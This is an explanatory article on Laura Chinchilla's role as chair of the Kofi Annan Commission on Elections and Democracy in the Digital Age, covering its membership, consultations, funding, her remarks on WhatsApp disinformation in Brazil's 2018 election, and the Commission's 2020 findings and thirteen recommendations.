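# Laura Chinchilla and the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age

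## How the Commission was formed, who sat on it and whom it consulted

The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age (KACEDDA) was an international panel that studied how social media and other digital technologies affect elections. Kofi Annan, the Ghanaian diplomat who led the United Nations from 1997 to 2006, convened it in 2018 through his foundation but died before it began work. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, chaired the remaining eleven members through a year of research and consultation in 2019. Its report, *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020), contains thirteen recommendations, addressed mainly to governments, election authorities and technology companies.

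Chinchilla, a political scientist, was Costa Rica's first female president, serving from 2010 to 2014. She later headed several election observation missions in the Americas, according to *Laura Chinchilla*, International IDEA's biography of its former board member. In 2015 she led the Organization of American States (OAS) mission to Mexico's federal elections. A year later she led the first OAS mission to the United States, which MercoPress covered in *First OAS Electoral Observation Mission to the US next November 8* (2016), and in October 2018 she led the OAS mission to Brazil.

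The Commission took its definition of electoral integrity from an earlier Annan panel, the Global Commission on Elections, Democracy and Security, which reported in 2012. Under this definition, an election must be based on "the democratic principles of universal suffrage and political equality" found in international agreements, and must be "professional, impartial, and transparent in its preparation and administration throughout the electoral cycle." The whole cycle matters because an honest count on election night does not make up for a voter register rigged months earlier.

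The Kofi Annan Commission defined disinformation as "the intentional dissemination of false or misleading information". Misinformation is also false, but the people who spread it do not mean to deceive. The Commission used three other terms without formally defining them. A platform is a company's service, such as Facebook, YouTube or WhatsApp, on which users publish or exchange content. An election management body is the public authority that organises a country's elections. The Global South means the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia.

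### From Annan's invitation to the published report

Annan had a personal reason to care about badly run elections, having mediated in Kenya after the flawed vote of 2007, when more than 1,200 people died and over 600,000 fled their homes. His worry about social media was newer. In May 2018 he visited Stanford University to recruit members and discuss his concerns, according to *FSI scholars join high-level commission on democracy in the digital age*, an announcement from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, to which several of the recruits belonged. One of them, the political scientist Stephen Stedman, had led the 2012 panel. He recalled that its members had plenty to say about campaign finance and barriers to voting, but "did not anticipate the role that social media would come to play."

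Annan died in August 2018. By 12 October, Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (PACS) had named the chair, the secretary-general and the other Stanford members in *The Program on Democracy and the Internet joins Kofi Annan Foundation Commission* (2018). The Commission launched on 14 January 2019, a date the Kofi Annan Foundation had set in advance in *The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age*, along with a plan for one year of research and consultations.

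The first meeting took place from 14 to 16 January, again at Stanford. On the last evening three members held a public discussion, which the student newspaper The Stanford Daily covered in *‘They muzzle technology’* (2019). Chinchilla opened by describing the benefits that technology had brought to Latin American elections. A year later the Commission launched its report at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then again at the United Nations in Geneva on 24 January 2020. The Foundation planned six months of advocacy after that.

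The Commission dates from 2018, did its work in 2019 and reported in January 2020, the date on the report itself. The Kofi Annan Foundation's page about the project dates the final report to "late 2019". That was the original plan, which the page probably repeats.

A second confusion concerns Chinchilla's title. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Laura Chinchilla*, gives her correct post in the heading but wrongly lists her in the text as "Chair of the Kofi Annan Foundation". Annan chaired the Foundation until his death, when it appointed the Swiss diplomat Jenö Staehelin as interim chair. The Foundation later announced Elhadj As Sy, then head of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, as Staehelin's successor. *How to Strengthen Democracy in the Digital Age*, Marcucci's account of the Geneva event, lists As Sy on the programme as chair of the Foundation's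 board and Chinchilla as chair of the Commission.

### Members and the division of work

The Commission counted twelve members. That figure includes Annan, who stayed on the list as "convening chairman" although he attended none of the meetings.

| Member | Country | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Kofi Annan, convening chairman | Ghana | Former UN Secretary-General |
| Laura Chinchilla, chair | Costa Rica | Former president |
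| Yves Leterme, vice-chair | Belgium | Former prime minister; secretary-general of International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, when the work began |
| Stephen Stedman, secretary-general | United States | Political scientist, Stanford |
| Toomas Hendrik Ilves | Estonia | Former president; visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
| Ernesto Zedillo | Mexico | Former president; director of a Yale centre on globalisation |
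| Noeleen Heyzer | Singapore | Former head of the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific |
| Ory Okolloh | Kenya | Lawyer and activist; investor in civic projects |
| Nathaniel Persily | United States | Law professor, Stanford |
| Alex Stamos | United States | Former chief security officer of Facebook; researcher at Stanford |
| Megan Smith | United States | Former US chief technology officer; company founder |
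| William Sweeney | United States | Head of the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), which assists election authorities |

Five members were American and four had Stanford ties, which fits poorly with the Commission's mandate. In her foreword to the report, Chinchilla wrote that Annan had asked the Commission "to look globally", with particular attention to the democracies of the Global South. Stedman explained in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World* that Annan thought the debate on technology and democracy focused far too much on Europe and the United States. Yet seven of the eleven people who did the work held posts at American institutions, counting Ilves at Stanford and Zedillo at Yale, and nobody on the panel came from Brazil or India.

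The members stressed their variety. Persily told the Freeman Spogli Institute that he expected them to disagree about both the problem and the remedy, which would force them to build consensus. Ilves called the United States and Europe "easy targets" and said that people were overlooking the trouble elsewhere. Both points are fair, and the panel of former presidents, election specialists and a former Facebook security chief had broad experience. But expertise on platforms does not include knowledge of how a campaign runs in Abidjan or Uttar Pradesh, and for that the Commission depended heavily on its consultations and on outside researchers.

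Most of the writing also happened at Stanford. The university's Program on Democracy and the Internet, which Persily co-directed, ran the Commission's work, with a small secretariat split between Stanford and the Foundation. Chinchilla chaired the Commission, with Leterme as her deputy. Stedman supervised the research and the consultations, and Chinchilla thanked him in the foreword for "his role in drafting the report." Laura Jakli, a doctoral student at Berkeley, led a team of four researchers under him. She and Samantha Bradshaw, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, also did much of the drafting and revising.

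The chapters are a joint text, so readers can't tell from them which sentences Chinchilla would have written herself. Readers who want her own views can look to the foreword, which she signed, and to her speeches and interviews.

The Commission also paid for background papers. Persily wrote one on the internet's challenge to democracy. Pablo Boczkowski, Eugenia Mitchelstein and Mora Matassi reviewed the evidence on social media in Latin America, and Tanja Bosch, Chipo Dendere and Admire Mare did the same for Africa. According to the foreword, there was also research from Asia.

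### The consultations

Chinchilla listed six countries in which the Commission consulted experts and authorities: Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India. It also met the European Commission and "leading actors from the internet and social media industries", whom she did not name. *Safeguarding the Legitimacy of Elections*, the Kofi Annan Foundation's statement on the launch, claimed "extensive consultations in every continent". Her list is narrower, with three countries in Africa, two in Latin America and only India in Asia. Marcucci, an intern at the Foundation who summarised Chinchilla's presentation in Geneva, omitted Kenya from the list.

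Only the Abidjan meeting has a full public account, *The Impact of Digital on Elections and Democracy in West Africa*, by the vice-chair, Leterme. The meeting took place on 6 April 2019, during a weekend of events on African governance organised by the Mo Ibrahim Foundation. Leterme's account begins with the question of whom people believe. Ramanou Kouferidji, the chairman of a television company in Benin, said, "People don't trust governments; they trust Facebook." Aïda Ndiaye, Facebook's representative for francophone West Africa, argued that the internet and social media offer welcome independent news in countries where people grew up with state-controlled media, which, in Leterme's summary, had all too often peddled propaganda. Her remarks drew "assent and criticism in equal measure".

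Leterme did not record who the critics were or how they argued their case. Amadou Ba of Senegal, the founder of a pan-African news company, came closest to answering them. He thought Africans were even more vulnerable to false news than others because internet access had spread fast and without regulation among people with little schooling. He cited the persistent rumour before Nigeria's 2019 election that President Muhammadu Buhari was dead, and footage, its origin still disputed, of an alleged massacre in Cameroon. He proposed fact-checking, which his company was setting up with partners. He did not want to restrict access, and called the internet a "human right" that must stay open and affordable.

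These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kouferidji described where people place their trust, and Ndiaye, who also had an employer to defend, explained why they might have turned away from official news. Neither point shows that what people read on Facebook is accurate. A Beninese voter may have good reason to doubt the state broadcaster and still believe a false rumour that a cousin shared.

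Participants at the meeting also disagreed about election technology. Pedro Pires, a former president of Cape Verde, said that its value depends on the honesty of the election management body. Alain Dogou, the vice-president of Côte d'Ivoire's election commission, answered that the technology had become far more transparent and reliable, but trust in results remained low. He blamed politicians who refuse to accept defeat and exploit doubts for their own gain.

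Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, warned that online harassment can be ruthlessly effective against women who stand for office or run elections. But she urged the Commission to take a balanced approach because civil society depends on social media, and she deplored recent internet shutdowns in Cameroon, Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a former head of UN peacekeeping, worried more broadly that social media is fast and informal while representative democracy is slow and formal, and that false news weakens trust in democratic institutions. Leterme concluded that the Commission would find it hard to write recommendations to suit every region.

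The case of Mexico is less clear. On 4 and 5 April 2019 the country's election management body, the National Electoral Institute (INE), held a large forum in Mexico City on democracy in the digital age. In INE's *Stephen Stedman* (2019), the organisers introduced Stedman as the Commission's Secretary-General. He told the audience that voters must regain confidence in institutions, largely through civic education, and that journalists and politicians should not repeat claims they know to be false. Facebook and Twitter sent speakers, and the Kofi Annan Foundation sent speakers for a session on technology and accountability. Boczkowski and Bradshaw, who both contributed to the Commission's work, were also on the programme.

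INE recorded the forum as the ninth in its own series of annual meetings on Latin American democracy, though it looks like part of the Commission's outreach. It is unclear whether the forum also served as the Mexican consultation.

There seems to be no separate public record of a meeting in Brazil, Kenya, South Africa or India, and the foreword gives neither dates nor participants. Chinchilla's part in the meetings is just as hard to establish. Leterme did not mention her in his account of the Abidjan meeting, and she was not on INE's programme. She may have attended other meetings, but there is no evidence either way.

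The report includes some of what the Commission heard. Legislators "from Europe to Latin America" complained that social media forced them to respond at once to every grievance and accusation, which left parliaments less room to deliberate and set their own agenda. In some countries, members of parliament, disproportionately women, had left politics because of online abuse and threats. The Commission considered the effect on the quality of government outside its mandate and asked for more research. It did not link its recommendations to particular meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the consultations changed anyone's mind.

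### Funding and independence

The Commission was funded by Facebook, Twitter, the Austrian government, the Open Society Foundation, the United Nations Foundation and the American investor William H. Draper III. An earlier list of funders named the Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation instead of Draper.

One objection is that two of the companies whose conduct the Commission had to judge helped fund it, and one of them also sent a representative to Abidjan to argue its case. The Kofi Annan Foundation had responded in advance that its funders "have no say in the formulation of the findings and recommendations" and that none of them had a seat on the Commission. It presented the mix of companies, governments, foundations and private donors as a way to encourage "constructive engagement" without any loss of independence.

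That reply addresses direct control, but not the subtler risk that a panel goes easier on a donor it hopes to keep talking to. The companies also had other links to the members. Stamos had only recently left Facebook, and Persily led Social Science One, a project that relied on Facebook to give academics access to its data. However, the Commission's report criticised the large platforms harshly, which is strong evidence against a bought verdict. The Foundation named its funders but not the amount each gave, so outsiders cannot judge how much the Commission needed the two companies' money.

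## What Chinchilla argued as chair

Chinchilla was working on the Commission's subject before the Commission met. In October 2018, as her appointment became public, she was leading the OAS observers at Brazil's general election. It was the first Brazilian election the OAS had observed, according to MercoPress' *OAS Observation Mission Visits Brazil ahead of October elections* (2018). She spoke there for the OAS, not for the Commission, but several of her later arguments first appear in her remarks to reporters in São Paulo.

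### Brazil, October 2018

The presidential race went to a run-off on 28 October between Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right former army captain, and Fernando Haddad of the left-wing Workers' Party. Three days before the vote, Chinchilla met Haddad and his running mate at their coalition's request. She then told the press that the spread of false news in Brazil was "unprecedented", according to *Spread of fake news in Brazil unprecedented, says OAS* (Mello, 2018), a report by the public news agency Agência Brasil. In her full sentence, she said more cautiously that what the observers saw "may be the first of its kind".

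Chinchilla also made a narrower claim about WhatsApp. New America's *How False News Haunted the Brazilian Elections* (2018) quotes her as saying this was the first time observers had seen "the use of WhatsApp to massively disseminate false news" in a democracy. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Fake news a 'constant worry' in Brazil vote, say OAS observers* (2018), gives her reasons. WhatsApp had 120 million users in a country of about 210 million. Its encryption stops third parties from reading messages, so the authorities struggle to investigate them. People also tend to believe what they receive on WhatsApp because it comes from someone they know. After the 2016 American election, her observers had watched for false news on public networks, but they "weren't prepared for" its move into private ones.

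That day she proposed voter awareness as the remedy. She said citizens had to learn to tell true information from false, with help from universities and the media.

She was speaking during a scandal over a report in the newspaper Folha de São Paulo that business owners were paying for bulk WhatsApp messages against the Workers' Party. Chinchilla received written allegations of such a scheme and passed them to the electoral authorities and the police. She also forwarded complaints from Bolsonaro's team, although she had not met the team. She was still criticized, according to Q Costa Rica's *Costa Rica’s Laura Chinchilla Criticized In Brazil Prior to Historic Election*.

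After the run-off, her mission published its preliminary findings in the OAS's *A Missão da OEA parabeniza o povo brasileiro que votou em paz* (2018). The observers acknowledged that false news had already appeared in other countries' elections, but described the mass use of encrypted systems to spread it as a new challenge. They also noted that the problem grew worse between the two rounds, when it reached WhatsApp, and that some of the disinformation attacked the electoral system. In a phone call days before the run-off, WhatsApp told the mission that it had removed hundreds of thousands of spam accounts and begun legal action against bulk messaging by companies.

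Brazil's case was not unprecedented in the broad sense. Chinchilla's Kofi Annan Commission wrote in January 2020 that the tactics of the 2016 American campaign had earlier been "developed, refined, and used" in Kenya, the Philippines and Nigeria, among other places. Brazil also had precedents of its own. New America described more than 100 fake Facebook and Twitter accounts that promoted politicians in 2014. It also described a BBC report that paid blogs had spread false news in favour of Dilma Rousseff's campaign in 2010, which Rousseff denied.

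The narrow claim passes this test, because the tactics the Commission meant were automated accounts and trolls that amplify disinformation, and it did not mention WhatsApp. But claiming a worldwide first requires a comparison with earlier elections in other countries where WhatsApp was popular, and Chinchilla offered none in her reported remarks. Three months later she listed Mexico and India alongside Brazil as places where people had used WhatsApp to spread rumours and stoke violence, though she gave no dates and did not tie the cases to election campaigns.

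Her claim about scale is also hard to check. Pablo Ortellado, a professor at the University of São Paulo, told New America that only 8 percent of the most-shared information in the public WhatsApp groups his team studied was correct. But anyone with a link can join a public group, unlike most WhatsApp conversations. Cristina Tardáguila, who ran the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa, thought Chinchilla's statement left no doubt that false news had been "a bad surprise". But she said in the Inter-American Dialogue's *How much is fake news influencing Latin elections* that it was too early to measure the effect on how people voted.

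The Atlantic Council, an American think tank that had tracked disinformation in the Brazilian, Mexican and Colombian elections, published a more detailed account in March 2019. In *Disinformation in Democracies*, Bandeira (2019) and her co-author Roberta Braga concluded that disinformation in Brazil was mainly "organic", meaning that real supporters passed it on out of conviction, without much help from bots or paid amplification. Bolsonaro's son Flávio, for example, helped spread videos that wrongly suggested fraud in the voting machines, and followers of such figures spread them further. When Bolsonaro's supporters urged one another to move to the social network Gab, their hashtag drew 25,000 mentions with no sign of automation.

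There were exceptions. In December 2018 Facebook removed the page of República de Curitiba, a widely read pro-Bolsonaro site, for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The Rio research institute ITS found accounts in public WhatsApp groups that had no names, used impersonal pictures and posted many messages at short intervals, which suggests automation.

The Atlantic Council's researchers worked from open data, so they could follow a story across Facebook and Twitter but could see little of WhatsApp, for which, as Bandeira and Braga acknowledged, nobody has comprehensive figures. Their finding is therefore weaker for WhatsApp, the network that worried Chinchilla and where the alleged bulk messaging took place, than for the open networks.

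"Organic" does not contradict "unprecedented", because Chinchilla was talking about the channel and its reach, while the researchers were asking who did the spreading. But the same project also found that false claims on WhatsApp repeated stories already circulating on Twitter and Facebook, according to *#ElectionWatch*, an article by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab. That is harder to reconcile with "unprecedented", since it suggests WhatsApp was one more outlet for familiar falsehoods, with less public scrutiny. If ordinary supporters did most of the sharing, voter education, which Chinchilla had recommended from the start, would help more than searching for hidden operators. Her mission went further and told parties, activists and sympathisers that they had an ethical duty to stop spreading falsehoods.

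### The Stanford panel, January 2019

Chinchilla was more optimistic at the Commission's first meeting. In a statement published by the Kofi Annan Foundation (2019), she said that new technologies had "unequalled potential" to meet citizens' hopes for democracy but also created new risks, and that the world "urgently needs a roadmap" for handling both. The Commission later printed a version of this statement at the front of its report.

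She was more specific at the public discussion on 16 January. "We in Latin America already have a good story in democracy," she said, and she credited part of that success to electoral technology, such as voter identification by fingerprint and websites that publish campaign finances. She said these tools had been "critical in avoiding fraud", which is common in a democracy's first years.

The Stanford Daily introduced these remarks by claiming that technology had helped displace military rule in Costa Rica. This looks like a reporter's mistake, because Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has not had a military government since. In the quoted remarks, Chinchilla was speaking about Latin America, where many countries emerged from military rule in the 1980s.

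Her praise for this technology is consistent with her alarm about Brazil, because the two concern different problems. A fingerprint check stops someone from voting twice or under another person's name, and a finance website lets journalists see who is paying for a campaign, but neither counters false rumours.

Her own OAS mission had also seen the limits of fingerprint checks three months earlier. In 75 percent of the Brazilian polling stations it visited for the run-off, the reader failed to recognise at least one voter, and the presiding officer had to unlock the voting machine. The rules provided for this, so those voters could still vote. The equipment helped, but it needed a competent official present to deal with such failures.

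Later in the discussion an audience member, Brian Blau, said he could not see why he would believe his friends over an electoral commission. Chinchilla answered that when traditional sources lose their credibility, "people only believe their families and friends." She had explained WhatsApp's power the same way in São Paulo. Her answer also suggests that official corrections have limited reach, because a voter who distrusts Brazil's electoral court has little reason to visit the website it had launched to debunk false stories.

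### The four dangers

Later that month, Chinchilla set out her fullest personal argument in *Digital Dangers to Democracy*, an opinion article published through Project Syndicate and, in French, in Le Monde. She accepted that technology's power to improve lives is "beyond question" and that false news and hate speech are old, but argued that the digital age had "unwittingly" made it easier for them to spread. She then named four dangers.

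Chinchilla warned of an election interference industry. She argued that while researchers study the 2016 American election to prevent interference, others study it to learn how to interfere. Consulting firms were already pitching social media campaigns, false news and micro-targeting (messages tailored to small groups of voters) as ways to swing an election, and she conceded no benefit from this trade. Any party could buy these services. Her example was the Senate race in Alabama, where allegations of online manipulation suggested that the industry would serve both American parties. She dated the race to 2018, but it took place in December 2017. She also asked how other countries would cope if outsiders could influence an election in one as powerful as the United States.

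Chinchilla's argument is weakest where it treats consultants' sales pitches as evidence that their product works. A pitch is good evidence only that a market exists. She also got the order of events backwards, at least by the Kofi Annan Commission's later account. The Commission wrote that firms such as the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had worked on elections in Africa, Asia and Latin America several years before their campaigns in the United States and Britain. If so, poorer democracies were the testing ground, which would have strengthened her case for looking beyond the West.

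Chinchilla expected people to search and compare less as they used voice assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Home, which usually give one answer where a search engine returns a list. She thought this would give "a few companies and algorithms" more power over what people know and believe. She cited no election in which the assistants had mattered, and she implied the harm to elections rather than explaining it. Presumably a voter who asked about a candidate would hear only one account, chosen by a company. She did not mention convenience or any other advantage of the assistants.

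Chinchilla warned about deepfakes, which are videos made with AI that viewers cannot tell from real footage. She asked readers to imagine a fabricated video of Iran's president ordering his generals to prepare an invasion of Israel, and how fast it would spread. She said people may believe such a fake and, as fakes multiply, may stop trusting video altogether. That loss of trust could do more damage in an election, because a candidate caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it as fake. Her example was hypothetical and concerned a war rather than an election. She conceded no benefit here either.

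**Encrypted messaging.** By then WhatsApp had more than 1.5 billion monthly users in 180 countries. Chinchilla compared the rumours and violence it had helped to spread in Brazil, Mexico and India with Facebook's part in communal violence in Sri Lanka, Myanmar and Bangladesh. Nobody can be held responsible for a rumour or an incitement that can't be traced to its source. This is the only one of the four for which she conceded a specific benefit, writing that anonymity and encryption are "potent protections" for people fighting for their democratic rights under murderous regimes.

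In January she concluded from that concealment that it is "hard to gauge" how far anyone uses WhatsApp to manipulate elections. In October she had spoken of a scope "never before seen". The two statements are hard to reconcile, since a scope that is hard to measure is also hard to compare with earlier cases. The January statement is better supported.

The article proposed no remedies, which is reasonable for the chair of a panel that was only about to start work.

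### Two forewords

Chinchilla returned to the subject in March 2019 in her foreword to the Atlantic Council's study, where she mentioned that she had laid out "the digital dangers" herself. She signed it "Chair, Kofi Annan Foundation", the same wrong title that appears in her World Economic Forum biography. She wrote that the 2018 elections had shown that people could use digital technology to spread falsehoods in ways that "can impact political decision-making and electoral outcomes". The word "can" is important because tracing who spread a story, as Bandeira and Braga did, does not show that it changed votes.

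Chinchilla's foreword discussed the response to disinformation and did not take up the finding about organic disinformation. She wrote that governments, companies, civil society and the media did not yet fully understand the problem and did not agree on what to do, and that the law lagged behind the technology. She asked how a society can fight disinformation and still protect freedom of expression, but did not answer. In an interview the previous August, she had leaned towards voluntary codes of conduct over binding laws.

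In her foreword to the Commission's report, published in January 2020, Chinchilla was more cautious about technology than in anything she had written the year before. She began with politics, writing that threats to democracy had become "more insidious" as people used legal and constitutional procedures against the system they were meant to protect. She also wrote that populist and "post-truth" movements were abusing digital technology to confuse citizens. She called the vulnerability of elections "symptomatic of larger processes of democratic erosion", among which she included political polarization, falling trust, attacks on the press, the decline of parties, and frustration with governments that fail to meet basic needs.

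She turned to social media only after this, and attributed the familiar criticisms to others. "Some claim" that it pushes people to political extremes. "Others argue" that it traps users in filter bubbles and echo chambers, where they meet only views like their own. Still others claim that personalised appeals to small groups of voters undermine open campaign debate. She neither endorsed nor rejected these claims, and wrote only that a debate about democratic erosion would be incomplete without examining technology's "factual role".

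A year earlier, in *Digital Dangers to Democracy*, Chinchilla had been much less guarded. She asked whether voters were becoming "captives" of Google's and Facebook's algorithms, and stated as fact that online monopolies could determine what much of a country sees and believes. None of the four dangers she described there appears by name in the 2020 foreword.

The change may reflect a year of research. Stedman, the Commission's secretary-general, told the Freeman Spogli Institute that some of the most prominent claims about social media lacked evidence or faced conflicting evidence. The change may also reflect the difference in format, since an opinion article has to warn readers and a foreword has to fit the joint text it introduces.

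The foreword isn't entirely consistent, though. Chinchilla called weak elections a symptom, then placed digital technology "at the center of these changes" and noted in the same sentence that people often blame it for them. She did not say whether technology causes the erosion or merely accompanies it. The recommendations she summarised also address only part of the problem she described. They would strengthen election authorities, set norms for campaigns, and prompt action by governments and technology companies. These are sensible aims, but they would not revive political parties or satisfy people's basic needs, so if she was right about the underlying problem, the Commission mostly addressed a symptom of it.

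### Presenting the report

When the Commission released its report at Davos in January 2020, Chinchilla's main point in the press release was that it was examining the Global South closely "for the first time". She said the world had mostly worried about digital threats and foreign manipulation in the West. The Commission was now looking at the Global South because new democracies there were especially vulnerable, although she said "promising democratic developments" were also under way. The release, reprinted as Modern Diplomacy's *Digital technologies* (2020), listed as a key finding that claims based on "inconclusive evidence" dominated the debate.

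"For the first time" is too strong if she meant that nobody had done this before. The Atlantic Council study, for which she wrote the foreword, had covered three Latin American democracies ten months earlier. The Freeman Spogli Institute more carefully called the Commission's work "one of the first reports" on the problem in the Global South. Her complaint about Western bias, which Annan had shared, is much easier to defend.

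She made the argument again on 24 January at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. According to Marcucci's paraphrase of her presentation, she explained how the report could help restore "lost trust" in democracy and why the Commission had concentrated on elections. The paraphrase also says the consultations had confirmed that elections in new democracies of the Global South, with their high polarization and low trust, are more open to technological abuse than others. Consultations alone could not confirm this. Meetings in Brazil or Côte d'Ivoire can show that a problem exists there, but showing that it is worse than in Italy or the United States requires comparing the countries. Persily presented the main lessons of the recommendations.

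Other members took the report to the Munich Security Conference in February. *Study* (von Hein, 2020), an article for the German broadcaster DW, named Ilves as one of the presenters and quoted Stamos, but did not mention Chinchilla. Ilves told DW that Cambridge Analytica had tried out its methods in the Global South before using them "in a trans-Atlantic context". Chinchilla described the opposite order in her article.

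Her next scheduled appearance was an online discussion in Spanish, which the Kofi Annan Foundation's *WEBINAR* notice advertised for Friday 29 May (2020, judging by the context). Mexico's electoral institute, INE, was to host it. Chinchilla was to lead the discussion and talk about the pandemic's effects in Latin America and how the region's governments could use technology to protect their elections.

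INE and the Foundation also held an online presentation of the Kofi Annan Commission's report, attended by election officials from several Latin American countries and a representative of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. This was probably the 29 May event at which Chinchilla was due to speak, since the hosts and format match, but the Council of Europe's short account gives no date or list of speakers. It remains unconfirmed whether she spoke.

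## What the report found and recommended

The Kofi Annan Commission's central finding was that social media intensifies polarization, distrust, partisan media and disinformation, all of which existed before it. The countries most at risk are therefore those where rival parties are already hostile, people distrust the press and the media take sides. Many newer democracies in the Global South fit this description, and the Commission expected their elections to attract hate speech, disinformation and interference "for the foreseeable future".

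The Commission called the effects of digital technology "neither uniform nor uniformly negative", and it cited research from Africa and Latin America that found small gains in voting and other political activity. Some coverage was more dramatic. *Elections Globally Are Under Threat. Here's How to Protect Them*, a notice from CDDRL, Stedman's research centre at Stanford, repeats a line from Wired that the Commission had found "irrevocable harm" to electoral integrity.

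### Older divisions, new tools

The United States was the Commission's main example. Polarization there has grown since the 1970s, and the Commission partly blamed partisan broadcasting. Cable news arrived in the 1980s, "hate radio" followed, and in 1987 the government dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to present opposing views. Social media then reached an audience that already distrusted the mainstream press.

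Surveys from the early 1980s to 2014 also show confidence in legislatures falling in Europe, Africa and the Americas, and rising slightly in Asia and Oceania. This is good evidence that distrust began before social media. The figures stop in 2014, so they don't show how much social media has added since.

The Commission worried most about affective polarization, which is hostility between supporters of rival parties, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Two neighbours who want the same tax rate are still affectively polarized if they regard each other's party as a menace.

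The Commission compared countries using a ranking of 178 countries by how respectful and fact-based their public debate is and how open opponents are to persuasion. Norway ranked first, followed by Switzerland and Denmark. The United States ranked 98th, India 102nd, Poland 109th, Brazil 117th and Hungary 127th.

This is only a rough measure of affective polarization, since politicians can debate politely even where voters loathe each other. It also gives limited support to the focus on the Global South, because Poland and Hungary are in Europe and the Commission noted that some of the largest increases in polarization were in Western Europe.

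The Commission based its claim that divided countries are easier to manipulate mainly on research about the United States and a comparison of four Western democracies. It is reasonable to infer that the claim also holds for Kenya or Indonesia, and the violence that followed online incitement in Myanmar and Sri Lanka supports that inference. But the Commission acknowledged that most research covers the United States and Europe, so the claim has the least research behind it for the countries the Commission cared about most.

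### Mutual security

The Commission argued that polarization threatens elections because it weakens mutual security, the shared confidence of rival parties that the loser will be allowed to compete again and the winner will be allowed to govern. The idea comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Stedman explained it to the Freeman Spogli Institute in terms of game theory, saying that mutual security turns an election from a single game into a repeated one, which gives the loser a reason to keep to the rules.

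A simple calculation shows how this works. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the Commission. Suppose a party has just lost. It expects to win half of all future elections, and each win is worth 1. It values each term at 0.8 of the one before, so the next election counts for 0.8, the one after for 0.64, and so on:

0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4

Conceding is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. If fighting the result, in the streets or by fraud, is worth 1, the party concedes.

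Suppose rumours convince the party that its rivals plan to shut it out for good, so it sees only a one-in-four chance that fair elections will continue. Conceding is now worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, while fighting is still worth 1, so the party fights. No votes have changed, and the rumours may be false. In this example, the party fights whenever it puts the chance of future fair elections below one half.

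Real parties don't calculate like this, and a fight can harm them far more than losing an election. Still, the example shows why Stedman could call social media an "acute threat" to democracy without claiming that it changes vote totals. Winners need confidence too, because they have less reason to allow another fair contest if they expect the losers to turn to violence or block their programme.

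The Commission could take disinformation seriously while denying that democracies are overwhelmed by it, because even a small amount of false news can do harm if it convinces one side that the other is stealing the election. It cited an estimate that the average American adult saw and remembered one false news article before the 2016 election. Low-quality or conspiratorial "junk news" made up 4 percent of what French Twitter users shared, but about a third of the links that Swedish users shared. In Brazil in 2018, it made up 1.2 percent of election content on Twitter, far less than Ortellado's findings on public WhatsApp groups might suggest.

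It is unclear how often online hate speech helps mobilise people to commit election violence. The Commission had only anecdotal evidence that it did so in Kenya after the 2007 election, the obvious test case.

### What the Commission could not establish

The Commission's best example of a question outsiders couldn't answer was whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones, as journalists had reported. The Commission found few rigorous studies, and their results conflicted. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a slight bias towards more radical videos. Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argued instead that extremist material had grown to meet demand.

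Both explanations can fit the same viewing history. Someone who watches ten extremist videos in a row may have followed YouTube's suggestions or gone looking for the videos. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what YouTube recommended, to whom and when, and only YouTube has those records. YouTube had also changed its system during the previous year, and outsiders could not tell whether this had made any difference.

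In its summary, the Commission was "confident" that social media does not cause large-scale polarization. But it also demanded platform data, partly because researchers need it to understand how social media affects polarization. The older trends justify saying that social media did not start polarization. The Commission should have been less confident, though, because nobody can say how much social media has contributed without that data.

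### Who was to blame

The Commission's harshest criticism was of the platforms. It wrote that they had let hate speech and disinformation go viral, denied evidence of harm, run smear campaigns against critics and reacted slowly. It also said they had "rushed their products" into Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Kenya without considering how people might use them in countries with a history of political violence.

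Politicians had used social media to stir up hatred and undermine trust in institutions. In the Philippines, supporters of Rodrigo Duterte threatened and harassed the journalist Maria Ressa online after she reported on his propaganda in the 2016 campaign. Consultants had made election manipulation an international business, although the Commission thought people had largely overstated how well Cambridge Analytica's psychological profiling worked. Traditional media had often repeated false stories instead of challenging them.

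In October 2019, three months before the report came out, Chinchilla (2019) wrote in *Post-Truth Politics Afflicts the Global South, Too* that social media is "a mere platform" and that real people and organisations produce the content on it. She compared it to a mirror of society and warned that "polishing the mirror may not be enough." The Commission put more emphasis on the platforms. It wrote that algorithms "are not neutral technologies", because companies design them to hold attention, which favours exciting falsehoods over dull facts. The report is more persuasive on this point, because platforms do more than reflect society when companies decide which posts millions of people see.

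### The thirteen recommendations

The Commission sorted its proposals into four groups.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Building capacity | 1. Invest in election management bodies, civil society and technical skills, and build an index of vulnerable elections |
| | 2. Set up cybersecurity teams that can help an election management body at short notice |
| Building norms | 3. Candidates and parties pledge to avoid deceptive digital practices |
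| | 4. Democracies agree a convention on foreign involvement in elections |
| | 5. Governments treat election technology as critical infrastructure |
| | 6. Sellers of election equipment adopt a code of conduct |
| | 7. International campaign consultants face common standards and certification |
| Action by public authorities | 8. Adapt political advertising law to the internet |
| | 9. Compel platforms to share data, report on abuse and label automated accounts |
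| | 10. Promote digital and media literacy |
| Action by platforms | 11. Make political advertising more transparent and let users refuse it |
| | 12. Build early warning systems and hire more local experts |
| | 13. Form a coalition against digital threats to elections |

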